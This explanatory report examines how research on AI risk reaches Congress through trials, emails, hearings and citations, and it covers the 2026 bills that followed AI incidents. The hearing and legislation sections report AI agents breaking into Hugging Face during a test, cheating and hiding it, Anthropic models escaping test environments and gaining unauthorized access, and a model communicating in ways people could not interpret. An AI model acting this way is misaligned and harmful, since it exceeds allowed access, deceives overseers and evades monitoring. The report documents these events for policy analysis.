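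It would also be wrong, or at least much too confident, for an aide who worries about AI to write that it "makes amateurs 40% more successful". The figure comes from an analysis the researchers added later, which pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42. The interval around that estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect or even reduced success. There is better evidence that AI helped people make partial progress. On 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the completion rate was higher in the AI group than in the internet group.

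Other research suggests that AI is more useful. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI had an accuracy of over 17% on biology tasks done on a computer, compared with about 5% for those without it. That is roughly three and a half times as high; the reported figure of "4.16×" more accurate is a ratio of odds. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, describes the evidence on laboratory work as mixed and cites newer models that give accurate guidance on difficult procedures.

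Suppose an aide has one page to prepare a committee member for a hearing where AI companies will testify. The memo could read as follows.

> **Subject: Ask AI companies whether their current models help lab novices**<br>
> Please ask the companies in writing, "Have you measured whether your most capable model helps people without training complete hazardous laboratory work? If so, how many people took part, and how many in each group succeeded?" The largest public trial found no clear benefit, so a witness may say that AI doesn't help amateurs in the laboratory, but the trial used models from the summer of 2025, and the companies have released better ones since. Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices eight weeks to do tasks that model the making of a virus. Of the 77 people with AI and the internet, 4 finished the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet. With so few finishers,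 the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate, and people with AI tended to get further before they failed. A separate study found that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory. One of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, which had a seat on the advisory board but no control over the design. Asking the question costs nothing, while a new trial would be expensive because it would need about four times as many people to detect a doubling reliably. The companies may object that publishing results could help an attacker, so the question asks only for totals, which this trial also published.

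The memo gives the number of people who finished because "5.2% against 6.6%" looks precise, even though the groups differed by only one person. It also replaces Hong and colleagues' term "underpowered" with an explanation of what that means for the result.

Some striking details are left out on purpose. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This was the trial's strongest result for a single task, but it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), and a memo that quoted only this task would be cherry-picking. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. That finding is easy to quote at a hearing, but it would leave the audience thinking that AI is harmless, which the trial doesn't show.

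A second page could hold the details a specialist would ask about. The AI models in the trial had no safety classifiers, the filters companies use to block dangerous requests, so participants faced fewer refusals than a member of the public might. But the participants were also new to using AI for this purpose, with only four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

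The request is small because the evidence doesn't favor any particular bill. This trial offers little support for the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would help DNA sellers check their customers, because the participants didn't have to buy anything. It offers little support for opposing AI regulation either. If the evidence can't support the request, the writer should look for other evidence or ask for less.

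### Getting the email opened

An aide will see none of this unless the email gets some attention. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly every one in the country. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only introduced the think tank and linked to its website. Each type had one version about technological competition and another about the ethics of AI, making six in all. In their own account of the study, Schiff and Schiff explain that one of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

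All the emails invited legislators to a webinar in December. The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register, or attended the webinar. Engagement was 34% higher for stories and 28% higher for expert information than for the control message. Schiff and Schiff conclude that the two work equally well. The ethical theme also did as well as the economic one in both parties.

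These are relative increases, so they show which email worked better but not how well any of them worked. A 34% increase means about one more office in every hundred if 3% respond to a plain message, and about ten more if 30% do. Part of the increase may also be due to the links, since a story or fact sheet is more interesting to click on than an organization's website.

The MIT Communication Lab advises scientists to use anecdotes instead of figures in letters to Congress where they can. Schiff and Schiff's experiment supports including a story, but not leaving out the figures, because expert information did about as well. The experiment doesn't show how legislators would react to a story about loss of control. Its emails went out a year before ChatGPT and described a real event, Williams's arrest, whereas a story about an AI catastrophe would have to be hypothetical.

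Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, and so did offices in states that hadn't yet passed any AI legislation. Congress has far more staff than most state legislatures, which should make its offices more likely to engage. But AI was a new subject for many offices in 2021, and aides who cover it today get a lot of email about it.

More legislators may open an email if its subject line mentions money, though the evidence is weaker than it first appears. For *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (2022), Purtle, Nelson and colleagues emailed 6,509 state legislators in March 2021 about child maltreatment and other harmful childhood experiences. One group received figures for their own state and an estimate of what maltreatment costs its public services. The second received the state figures without the cost estimate, and the third only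 national figures. The subject lines differed in the same way.

Of the legislators sent an email that mentioned costs, 22.8% opened it, compared with 14.8% of those sent state figures only and 18.5% of those sent national figures. (Purtle and colleagues call the first rate 42.6% higher than the second, but they seem to have divided the gap by the average of the two rates. The ordinary relative increase is 54%.) But legislators in all three groups were about equally likely to click through to the one-page policy brief (3.3%, 3.2% and 2.9%).

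Even the effect on opening is uncertain. Purtle and colleagues assigned whole states to each group so that legislators in the same building wouldn't compare different versions, which means the experiment compared 50 states rather than 6,509 independent people. Legislators in some states open far more email than those in others, and when the researchers took this into account, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. After that adjustment, the experiment could have detected only an effect that multiplied the odds of opening by more than six. The two groups without cost figures also swapped ranks when a second email went out two weeks later, which suggests that luck played a part.

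The increase came entirely from Democrats. Among them, 28.4% opened the email about costs, compared with 19.3% for the one with national figures. For Republicans the rates were 17.4% and 17.8%. Purtle and colleagues had expected economic evidence to work in both parties, and in an earlier survey Republican legislators had said they valued it more than Democrats did. Legislators' survey answers may be a poor guide to which emails they open. Advocates who plan to win over Republican offices by putting the economic cost of an AI disaster in the subject line should probably test that first.

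The most useful finding here is that only about one in six legislators who opened the first email clicked on the link. An email about the trial by Hong and colleagues should therefore give both the result and its caveats in the message itself, because most readers won't see caveats that are only in the attachment.

### Fact sheets by email for a year

A single email is easy to ignore, but researchers can send several. The Penn State team whose matching program tested personal meetings in Congress has tested this in state legislatures, using a method it calls SCOPE. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial, in which the team randomly assigned three quarters of about 4,000 state legislators on health committees to receive emails during the first year of the COVID pandemic. The rest received none.

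Legislators and their staff received up to 75 emails each, one or two a week. In each email, the researcher who had written the fact sheet briefly introduced themselves, explained why the subject mattered at that moment, gave a link, and offered to answer questions. The fact sheets were one or two pages long and summarized a body of research, not a single study. The team chose subjects that legislative staff had been asking about, such as overdoses and domestic violence during the pandemic, and tested different wordings as it went along. On average, each mailing led to two real exchanges with an office, such as a request for a meeting or an invitation to testify.

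The researchers then counted social media posts about COVID that contained research language, using a list of about 200 phrases. Legislators who received the emails wrote 24% more of these posts than the control group (95% confidence interval 4% to 48%). The team estimates the increase at 789 posts. If everyone in the group was sent all 75 emails, that is about one more post per 300 emails.

The 24% comes from a statistical model that accounts for the many legislators, about 70%, who never posted anything of the kind. Legislators who were sent the emails averaged 1.59 posts, and those who were not averaged 1.36, a difference of 17%. By a rough calculation, this difference could be due to chance. The model suits this kind of data better than a plain average does, but the 24% is less certain than it appears because it depends on the model.

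The language of the posts also changed. Posts that mentioned data or statistical methods rose by 67%, and those that used concepts from research, such as risk factors, rose by 28%. Posts about producing or sharing new research fell by 69%. The abstract gives this fall as 31%, but the rate was 0.31 times that of the control group. Scott and colleagues suggest that legislators who were getting plenty of research saw less need to ask for more. If so, this could be awkward for AI safety advocates, who often want Congress to pay for research as well as use it.

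The team didn't check whether the posts described the research correctly. A post that misquoted a fact sheet would have counted as a success if it used one of the phrases. The trial also can't separate the effect of the research from the effect of 75 friendly emails, because the control group received nothing. In 2020, people were also more eager to hear about COVID than they usually are about any other subject. Scott and colleagues say the findings don't carry over to other periods or topics.

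### From an opened email to a changed vote

These experiments measured different outcomes, some much closer to a decision than others. The table ranks the outcomes by how much each one commits a legislator.

| What the legislator or office does | Experiments that measured it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the email | Purtle and colleagues | 22.8%, 14.8% and 18.5% in the three groups |
| Clicks on a link to the evidence | Purtle and colleagues | About 3% in every group |
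| Clicks on material, or registers for or attends a webinar | Schiff and Schiff | 34% more with a story and 28% more with expert information |
| Asks the researcher for advice | Purtle and colleagues | About 0.3%, with no difference between groups |
| Uses research language in public | Scott and colleagues | 24% more posts |
| Cosponsors a bill | None of the three | – |
| Changes the text of a bill | None of the three | – |
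| Votes differently | None of the three | – |

The People Lab study has no place in the table, because its officials made choices about imaginary programs.

Of the 6,509 legislators who received Purtle and colleagues' first email, 1,220 opened it, 208 clicked on the brief and 16 asked for advice. Mentioning costs seems to have raised only the number who opened the email. So even if a new subject line doubles the number of people who open an email, that shows very little about what they will do afterwards. The 16 who asked for advice may matter more than all the others, because they have told the researcher that they want help.

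Public posts are closer to a decision, but legislators can easily post about research without changing their position. Legislators may also respond less to some senders than to others, since the research report that a college's lobbyist emailed them produced no extra tweets.

Researchers have measured the later steps mostly after conversations, as in Zelizer's briefings and the trial of the matching program in Congress. The New Mexico experiment measured how written information affected votes, but that information was polling from each legislator's own district, and briefs on AI risk usually contain no comparable data.

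Researchers could test the effect of emails to Congress by counting cosponsors, which costs almost nothing because the names are public. With a single bill, though, the experiment could reliably detect an effect only if the emails raised the share of members who sign from 5% to about 12% or more. The organizers would do better to copy Zelizer's design by using a dozen or more AI bills and randomly choosing which ones to email each office about. Congress has enough AI bills before it for this design.

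## Hearings, committee documents and think tank reports

Congress publishes most of what people tell its committees, so hearings leave a far better record than emails and private briefings. Hearings also let a researcher speak to legislators directly instead of through an aide.

### Witnesses and their testimony

The chair invites most of the witnesses, and the minority party usually chooses one or two. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), the notice for a hearing on June 11, lists a typical panel. One witness came from the Information Technology Industry Council, the trade association whose institute flew congressional aides to Austin. The Hudson Institute and the American Enterprise Institute, both right-leaning think tanks, supplied one each, and the fourth came from AI Now, a research group critical of the industry. Presumably the Republican chair, Tim Scott,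 chose the first three and the Democrats chose the fourth. A senator new to the subject could easily mistake a split like this for the division among experts, when it reflects how the parties divided the seats.

Disputes over the witness list can begin before the hearing. In a letter to Scott three days before the hearing, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted, the writer complained that several key witnesses were missing, including Trump administration officials.

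Researchers often get onto a witness list because a committee aide already knows them. In the Penn State matching program, for example, aides invited researchers to testify after hearing them at a briefing. House rules require witnesses from outside the government to disclose related federal grants and any money from foreign governments, but not corporate or foundation donors. A member who wants to know who funds a think tank therefore usually has to ask.

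Witnesses submit written testimony beforehand and then get about five minutes to speak. Staff use the written version to prepare questions, and it can include evidence that doesn't fit into the speech. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) contains the short talk Daniel Kokotajlo gave to a Senate subcommittee and a link to the full text. Kokotajlo left OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. He spent most of his five minutes on why companies that hand AI research over to AI systems may stop noticing when those systems misbehave. He then asked that the companies be more open and that they use less computing power to automate AI research.

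After a hearing, members can send questions for the record, but only to witnesses who testified, so a company can avoid them by declining to appear.

### What a hearing is for

Some legislators hold hearings to learn. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* quotes Rep. Josh Brecheen, an Oklahoma Republican and subcommittee chair, who called a hearing on cybersecurity and emerging technology "such an exploratory exercise for so many of us that are not experts". A researcher can be most useful at such a hearing, because the members haven't yet decided what they want to hear.

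A hearing also creates a record of what witnesses said, which people can use later. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators that an agency should license powerful AI systems. He had dropped that position when he testified again in May 2025, though he may have changed his mind or followed the politics. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by thezvi, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who compared the two appearances and noted that the senators had changed too, from wanting to rein AI in to wanting to build more of it.

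Other hearings mainly support a position the chair already holds. At the same 2025 hearing, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked all four witnesses what would happen if the United States adopted a "heavy-handed" European approach to regulation. They agreed it would be disastrous. In Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, he calls this some of the day's most consequential testimony and says the witnesses came from different parts of the AI universe. All four were executives, from OpenAI, Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the data center company CoreWeave. Their agreement is weak evidence about regulation, because all four worked in the industry and because few people would defend a policy that the questioner had just called heavy-handed.

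A hearing's title can also reveal its purpose. A Senate Commerce subcommittee called its March 2026 hearing on AI "Less Hype, More Help", and industry witnesses there described AI as a way to fill labor shortages and save lives, according to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat*. Democrats also use hearings to advance their aims. As the minority, they can't schedule a markup, but they can use the chair's hearing to demand one in public. At the Banking Committee's June hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren and other members called for a markup of a bipartisan bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China, as the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026) reports.

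### The AI Insight Forums of 2023

In autumn 2023 the Senate tried a different format: nine closed meetings, called AI Insight Forums, where senators could listen to a large group of invited experts argue with one another. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held them with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, skipped the first one and criticized his colleagues for shutting the public out.

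The eighth forum, on December 6, was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The guests included three prominent computer scientists. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had warned of catastrophe, while Andrew Ng thought such warnings would lead to rules that stifled innovation. OpenAI and Anthropic each sent a researcher, and other guests came from investment, labor and civil society groups. Malo Bourgon, who runs the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in his written statement that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI systems.

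Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, makes the skeptical case in *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios* (2023). Omaar objects to the phrase "God-like AI" and compares the fear of it to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The comparison is weaker than it looks. Physicists could point out that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without harm, but no comparable record exists for AI systems more capable than people.

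Omaar still wrote that policymakers would have to contend with the risk, because some experts took it seriously and policymakers couldn't know who was right. She doubted that a body like the UN's climate panel would work for AI safety, because the research was too thin to support a solid consensus. She proposed an institute modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which would define artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across all kinds of tasks), develop tests for it, and plan a response in case anyone built it. So the disagreement was more about how likely the danger was, and how much to restrict companies before anyone could measure it, than about whether to prepare.

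The four senators published a roadmap in May 2024. Its best-known recommendation was to raise spending on nonmilitary AI research and development to at least $32 billion a year. On risk, the senators asked committees to work out when the government should require companies to test models before release, to define AGI, and to estimate how likely it was and how dangerous it would be. They had put much the same questions to the experts in December. The request about AGI resembles Omaar's proposal, but several people in the room could have inspired it, and because the discussion was private, outsiders can't tell who did.

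The roadmap left the bills to the committees, and no comprehensive AI law followed. The forums may have taught the senators a lot, but only the committees could mark up bills, and their chairs did not have to follow the roadmap. Senators still use the private format. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sanders planned a private briefing for senators of both parties on September 16, 2026, with Geoffrey Hinton among the speakers. Senators can admit ignorance more easily in private, but outsiders cannot check what the experts tell them there.

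### A hearing on rogue AI agents

Two weeks later, on September 30, Hawley held a public hearing on much the same subject, which he called "rogue AI", in the Senate Homeland Security subcommittee he chairs. In July, AI agents from OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability.

Chris Painter, the president of the evaluation group METR, told the senators that OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents and that around 700 of them took part in the break-in. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, asked for independent evaluations throughout a model's development. Paul Ohm, a law professor, recommended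 strict liability when agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure, which would make developers pay even if they had been careful. Kokotajlo and an expert on industrial cybersecurity were the other witnesses.

Altman did not attend, and Hawley said that he had declined an invitation. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), OpenAI replied that the invitation had arrived on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks. OpenAI could therefore make its case to Congress in private without answering questions in public next to its critics. Solender and Curi (2026) reported on September 10, in *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*, that Hawley had opened an investigation into the break-in. He had also sent the company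 16 written questions to answer by October 1, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

Some of the questions produced useful information. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months," and explained that researchers had seen this in an OpenAI model the year before. Any senator could understand the exchange, and anyone drafting a rule on monitoring can now find it in the record.

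Other senators mostly repeated positions they already held. Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst said, as the president does, that the United States had to stay ahead of China, while Democrats asked for mandatory safety standards. Hawley broke with most of his party and argued that companies should pay for the damage their agents do.

The hearing can't have been the source of the legislation that immediately followed it, because Hawley had announced a liability bill the day before. By October 1 he had introduced one with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, that would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with criminal as well as civil penalties, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. He and another Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, had also been pressing Senate leaders for a vote on a separate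 AI bill since at least mid-September, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. A week after the hearing, Rep. Lori Trahan announced the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. There is no evidence that the hearing prompted her bill.

Any influence the hearing had would show up in the bill's details. Hawley first described his bill as making companies liable for reckless design, a much weaker standard than the strict liability Ohm recommended. If a later version adopts strict liability for critical infrastructure, Ohm's testimony will be a plausible reason. The bill is further from what Kokotajlo requested, because liability for hacking would neither open the companies to inspection nor reduce what they spend on automating research. The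 committee doesn't appear to have taken up the Hawley–Murphy bill since the hearing, and little time is left in this Congress.

### Which science the parties cite

One hearing can show how research reaches Congress, but not how often it does. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examines which party's committees cite more research. It covers 49,345 congressional documents, made up of committee reports since 1995 and hearings since 2001, and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks that lean clearly left or right. The researchers matched the references in these documents to a database of 122 million scientific publications.

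Citing science has become more common. The share of documents with at least one scientific reference rose from under 20% in 1995 to over 35% in 2020. But documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. Among think tanks, left-leaning ones were more than five times as likely to do so as right-leaning ones. (These figures come from a type of model that usually gives ratios of odds. If the 1.8 is such a ratio, and 30% of documents from Republican-controlled committees cited science, the Democratic share would be about 44%, not 54%.)

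Furnas and colleagues also compared the same committees before and after they changed hands, so the committees' subjects don't explain the difference. A switch from Republican to Democratic control brought an average of 196 more scientific citations per committee over the next two years. There was no comparable change in the years before a switch, so the committees probably weren't already moving in that direction.

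The parties also cite different papers. Only 5% to 6% of the cited papers appeared in documents from both parties. To estimate the overlap expected by chance, Furnas and colleagues shuffled the citations between the parties while keeping each party's total and each paper's total the same. They got 12% to 13%, about twice the real figure. Most of the papers had only one citation and so couldn't have been shared. Among papers that congressional documents cited at least twice, both parties cited 31%, compared with 59% expected by chance.

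Different priorities explain some of this gap, but it remained even when the documents had nearly identical titles. For example, a left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank each published a report on the minimum wage. The first report mostly cited research on how a higher minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the second mostly cited research on how it affects employment. Only one of the 62 papers they cited appeared in both reports. An aide who read only one report would have found real research, but mostly on one of these effects.

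Trust may be part of the reason. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government, including congressional staff, lobbyists and officials. Among Democrats, 96% trusted scientists at least partially to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64% of Republicans. AAAS, the scientific society that runs the largest fellowship program, was rated very trustworthy on policy questions by 41% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans. Its name on a brief about AI risk could therefore help in a Democratic office but do little, or even harm, in a Republican one.

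The study has some weaknesses. It left out centrist think tanks, so the fivefold difference applies only to those that lean left or right. Scientists in the United States are mostly Democrats and may do more research on subjects that Democrats care about, which would give that party more to cite. Data for Progress, a left-leaning polling organization, helped fund the study. The data and code are public, so skeptics can check the results.

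### Why a citation doesn't show influence

Most of the committee documents in the study were hearing transcripts and prepared witness statements. If a professor attaches 80 references to her testimony, the study counts them as the committee's citations, even if no member reads them. The party gap was also widest in these documents, so it may reflect what each party's witnesses cite more than what legislators know. But in a preliminary check, Furnas and colleagues found that Republicans were no more likely than Democrats to rely on witnesses from outside universities and research organizations, so the gap isn't simply a result of Republicans inviting fewer researchers.

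Even when a legislator or aide chooses a citation, they may do so after making the decision. Akerlof and colleagues found that congressional staff usually do this. A citation looks the same whether it changed someone's mind or was only added to a speech, and Furnas and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish these uses.

Experts can also influence legislation without being cited. If an engineer phones a committee lawyer and persuades them to rewrite a definition, neither the bill nor the committee's report will mention it. Tracing influence through citations is particularly hard for research on AI risk, much of which appears in preprints, company documents and reports from nonprofits. Preprints made up less than 2% of the papers that committees of either party cited. The most important evidence at Hawley's hearing came from METR's investigation, which a study of journal citations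 would probably miss.

Researchers could test influence better by following one provision through successive drafts of a bill, noting what changed after each briefing or hearing, and asking the staff why. This is slow, and offices rarely share drafts, but one well-documented change would be better evidence of influence than many citations in footnotes.

### Papers, bills and laws on HIV

In *From GRID to gridlock* (2013), political scientist Matthew Platt and biomedical engineer Manu Platt asked whether Congress does more about a subject after scientists make progress on it. They counted every bill, hearing and law on HIV/AIDS from 1981 to 2010, along with the 500 most-cited scientific papers on the disease. They then estimated how the number of major papers in one year related to what Congress did in the next, taking into account news coverage, which party was in control and major events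 such as the basketball player Magic Johnson's announcement that he had HIV.

Each additional major paper was associated with about 0.8 more bills the following year, but papers had no statistically significant relationship with hearings or laws. Every 100 additional articles in *The New York Times* were associated with about four more bills and 0.7 more laws. Only major events were associated with more hearings, about seven more in years that had one.

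Platt and Platt conclude that science affected which bills members introduced but not what happened to them. Their reading is reasonable, but the study can't rule out an effect on laws. In the early years, at most eight of the 50 to 100 bills introduced each year became law. If the extra bills passed at the same rate, 0.8 more bills per paper would produce less than about an eighth of a law. The study's estimate was 0.04 laws per paper, but its uncertainty range includes 0.1. Major papers may therefore have led to extra bills that passed at the usual low rate.

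The evidence is also thin. It covers only 29 years, and the link between papers and bills appears only after the adjustments, not in the raw counts. Something else, such as activists pressing both scientists and Congress, could have produced the papers and the bills.

Platt and Platt also argue that better treatments helped turn HIV from a concern of liberal Democrats into a concern of both parties. Republicans began introducing many more bills on it after they won Congress in 1994, and later backed President George W. Bush's program to pay for treatment abroad. The drugs made such a program possible, but Republicans also had a president who wanted it. The new consensus was mostly about the epidemic in other countries, and Platt and Platt think this hurt domestic programs.

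The finding about hearings may be the most useful one for AI risk. Researchers had been publishing papers on deceptive AI for years, but Hawley's subcommittee met because AI agents had broken into a company.

### How AI policy became partisan

Unlike HIV, which became less partisan over time, AI may be becoming more partisan. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, examines AI policy in state legislatures from 2019 to 2022, when there was little party division. The researchers surveyed 129 legislators and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

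About 65% of the legislators surveyed preferred to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. But the parties disagreed about how to do it. Two thirds of Democrats favored formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, and Republicans were 31 percentage points less likely to support building up the government's own expertise. Only about 2% of those invited responded, so the exact figures aren't reliable, but the debates followed the same pattern.

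In Idaho, supporters of a 2019 bill first said it would stop racial bias in software that judges use to decide whom to release before trial. Opponents denied that the software was biased. The sponsor, a Republican, then dropped the requirement that the software be free of bias but kept the requirement that its workings be public, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would analyze their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment requiring certain employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired.

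In Colorado, a 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI passed on a party-line vote. Industry witnesses testified on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other, and no academics took part. In 2022, six academics testified in favor of a bill restricting the use of facial recognition by schools and the police, and some Republicans supported it. Jacobson and colleagues think academics can help keep an issue bipartisan. Two bills aren't enough to establish this, especially since the second restricted the government instead of an industry, and a police chiefs' association also wanted a pause. But the survey gives the idea some support, because both parties ranked academics second among seven groups to consult on AI's social and ethical effects.

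The study covers only bills that became law, so it can't show how often party conflict killed a bill. Its coverage also ends at about the time ChatGPT came out. Jacobson and colleagues expect fewer opportunities for bipartisan agreement as lobbying becomes better organized and proposals get more demanding. But AI risk doesn't yet divide Congress neatly by party. Hawley has written bills with two Democrats, and his main opponents on the subject include his own party's leaders.

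Accurate findings and a measured tone therefore aren't enough to make a researcher seem neutral. The choice of problem favors a side, as it did in the two minimum wage reports, and so does the choice of remedy. Many Republican aides will probably see a brief on loss of control over AI as a Democratic proposal if it recommends a new federal agency, however careful the evidence is. The same evidence has a better chance with both parties if the brief recommends a reporting requirement, though the Illinois vote shows that even reporting can divide them on a subject they already fight over.

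Researchers can respond to this by separating the finding from the remedy, so that a legislator who dislikes the remedy can still use the finding. They can also cite the strongest research that the other side relies on, which the documents in Furnas and colleagues' study seldom did. Weakening every recommendation would be a poor response, because a weak rule may not reduce the risk even if everyone accepts it.

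## How incidents and public warnings open the way for legislation

It took a break-in to bring about Hawley's hearing, which probably would not have surprised the political scientist John Kingdon. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he studied health and transportation policy in the late 1970s through 247 interviews with congressional staff, officials, lobbyists and researchers. He wanted to know why some subjects suddenly become urgent in Washington while others that may be just as serious never do.

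Kingdon concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop mostly separately. A crash or an alarming statistic makes people notice a problem. Specialists spend years working out proposals, often before anyone in power wants one. Politics changes with events such as elections. When an urgent problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, a policy window opens, and legislation can advance for a short time. The window closes if news coverage shifts to other subjects, if an attempt to legislate fails, or if people feel they have dealt with the problem.

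Nobody has time to develop a proposal from scratch while the window is open, so legislators use what already exists. If Kingdon is right, research on AI risk has most of its influence before legislators ask for it. Green-Lowe made the same argument in defending the Center for AI Policy's model bill. But the theory is easy to apply in hindsight, because anyone can explain a bill's passage or failure afterward by saying whether the window was open. Congress in 2026 is a better test than most because the drafts and the incidents have dates.

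### From the June draft to the September stalemate

Some proposals were ready well before the incidents. In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to a Department of Energy program for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. One stated purpose of the program is to give Congress the data it needs to oversee AI (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025).

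Obernolte and Trahan's draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is dated June 2. It already had a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act followed on June 25 and appears to be the bill covered in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

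OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI didn't notice for about a week. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had also escaped from test environments and gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

Two House bills followed on July 23. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act presented it as a response to the break-in, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The other bill, Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, came from their June draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

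The FRONTIER Act would place more requirements on bigger companies. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every developer of a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a public plan for managing catastrophic risk and a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether their precautions are good enough. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days, then for renewable 90-day periods.

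Between June and July, the sponsors also reduced the audits from twice a year to once a year and narrowed the limit on state regulation. The draft would have stopped states from passing new AI regulations for three years. The bill's limit covers only transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks from frontier AI, but it appears to be permanent.

*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, August 24, 2026) reported that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted the bill to cover containment, or how companies keep a model inside its test environment. He cited the Hugging Face break-in as his reason and pushed for a markup in September.

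In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). On September 9 OpenAI emailed congressional offices, urging them to pass safety legislation. The next day, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. The negotiators were Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune. Sources told Semafor that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Hawley sent OpenAI his 16 questions at about the same time.

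According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the Senate draft would require companies to show that they take reasonable precautions against harm. It would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. The article appeared on September 14, the day President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax".

On September 16, House leaders received the letter about "warning shots", signed by seven Democrats and three Republicans. The signers pointed out that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills. But the House was about to recess until after the elections, and Speaker Johnson had canceled the last day of votes. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) judged the same day that the chance to act before the midterms was essentially gone. By September 29, the Senate talks had stalled as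 well. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that any markup would have to wait until the weeks after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

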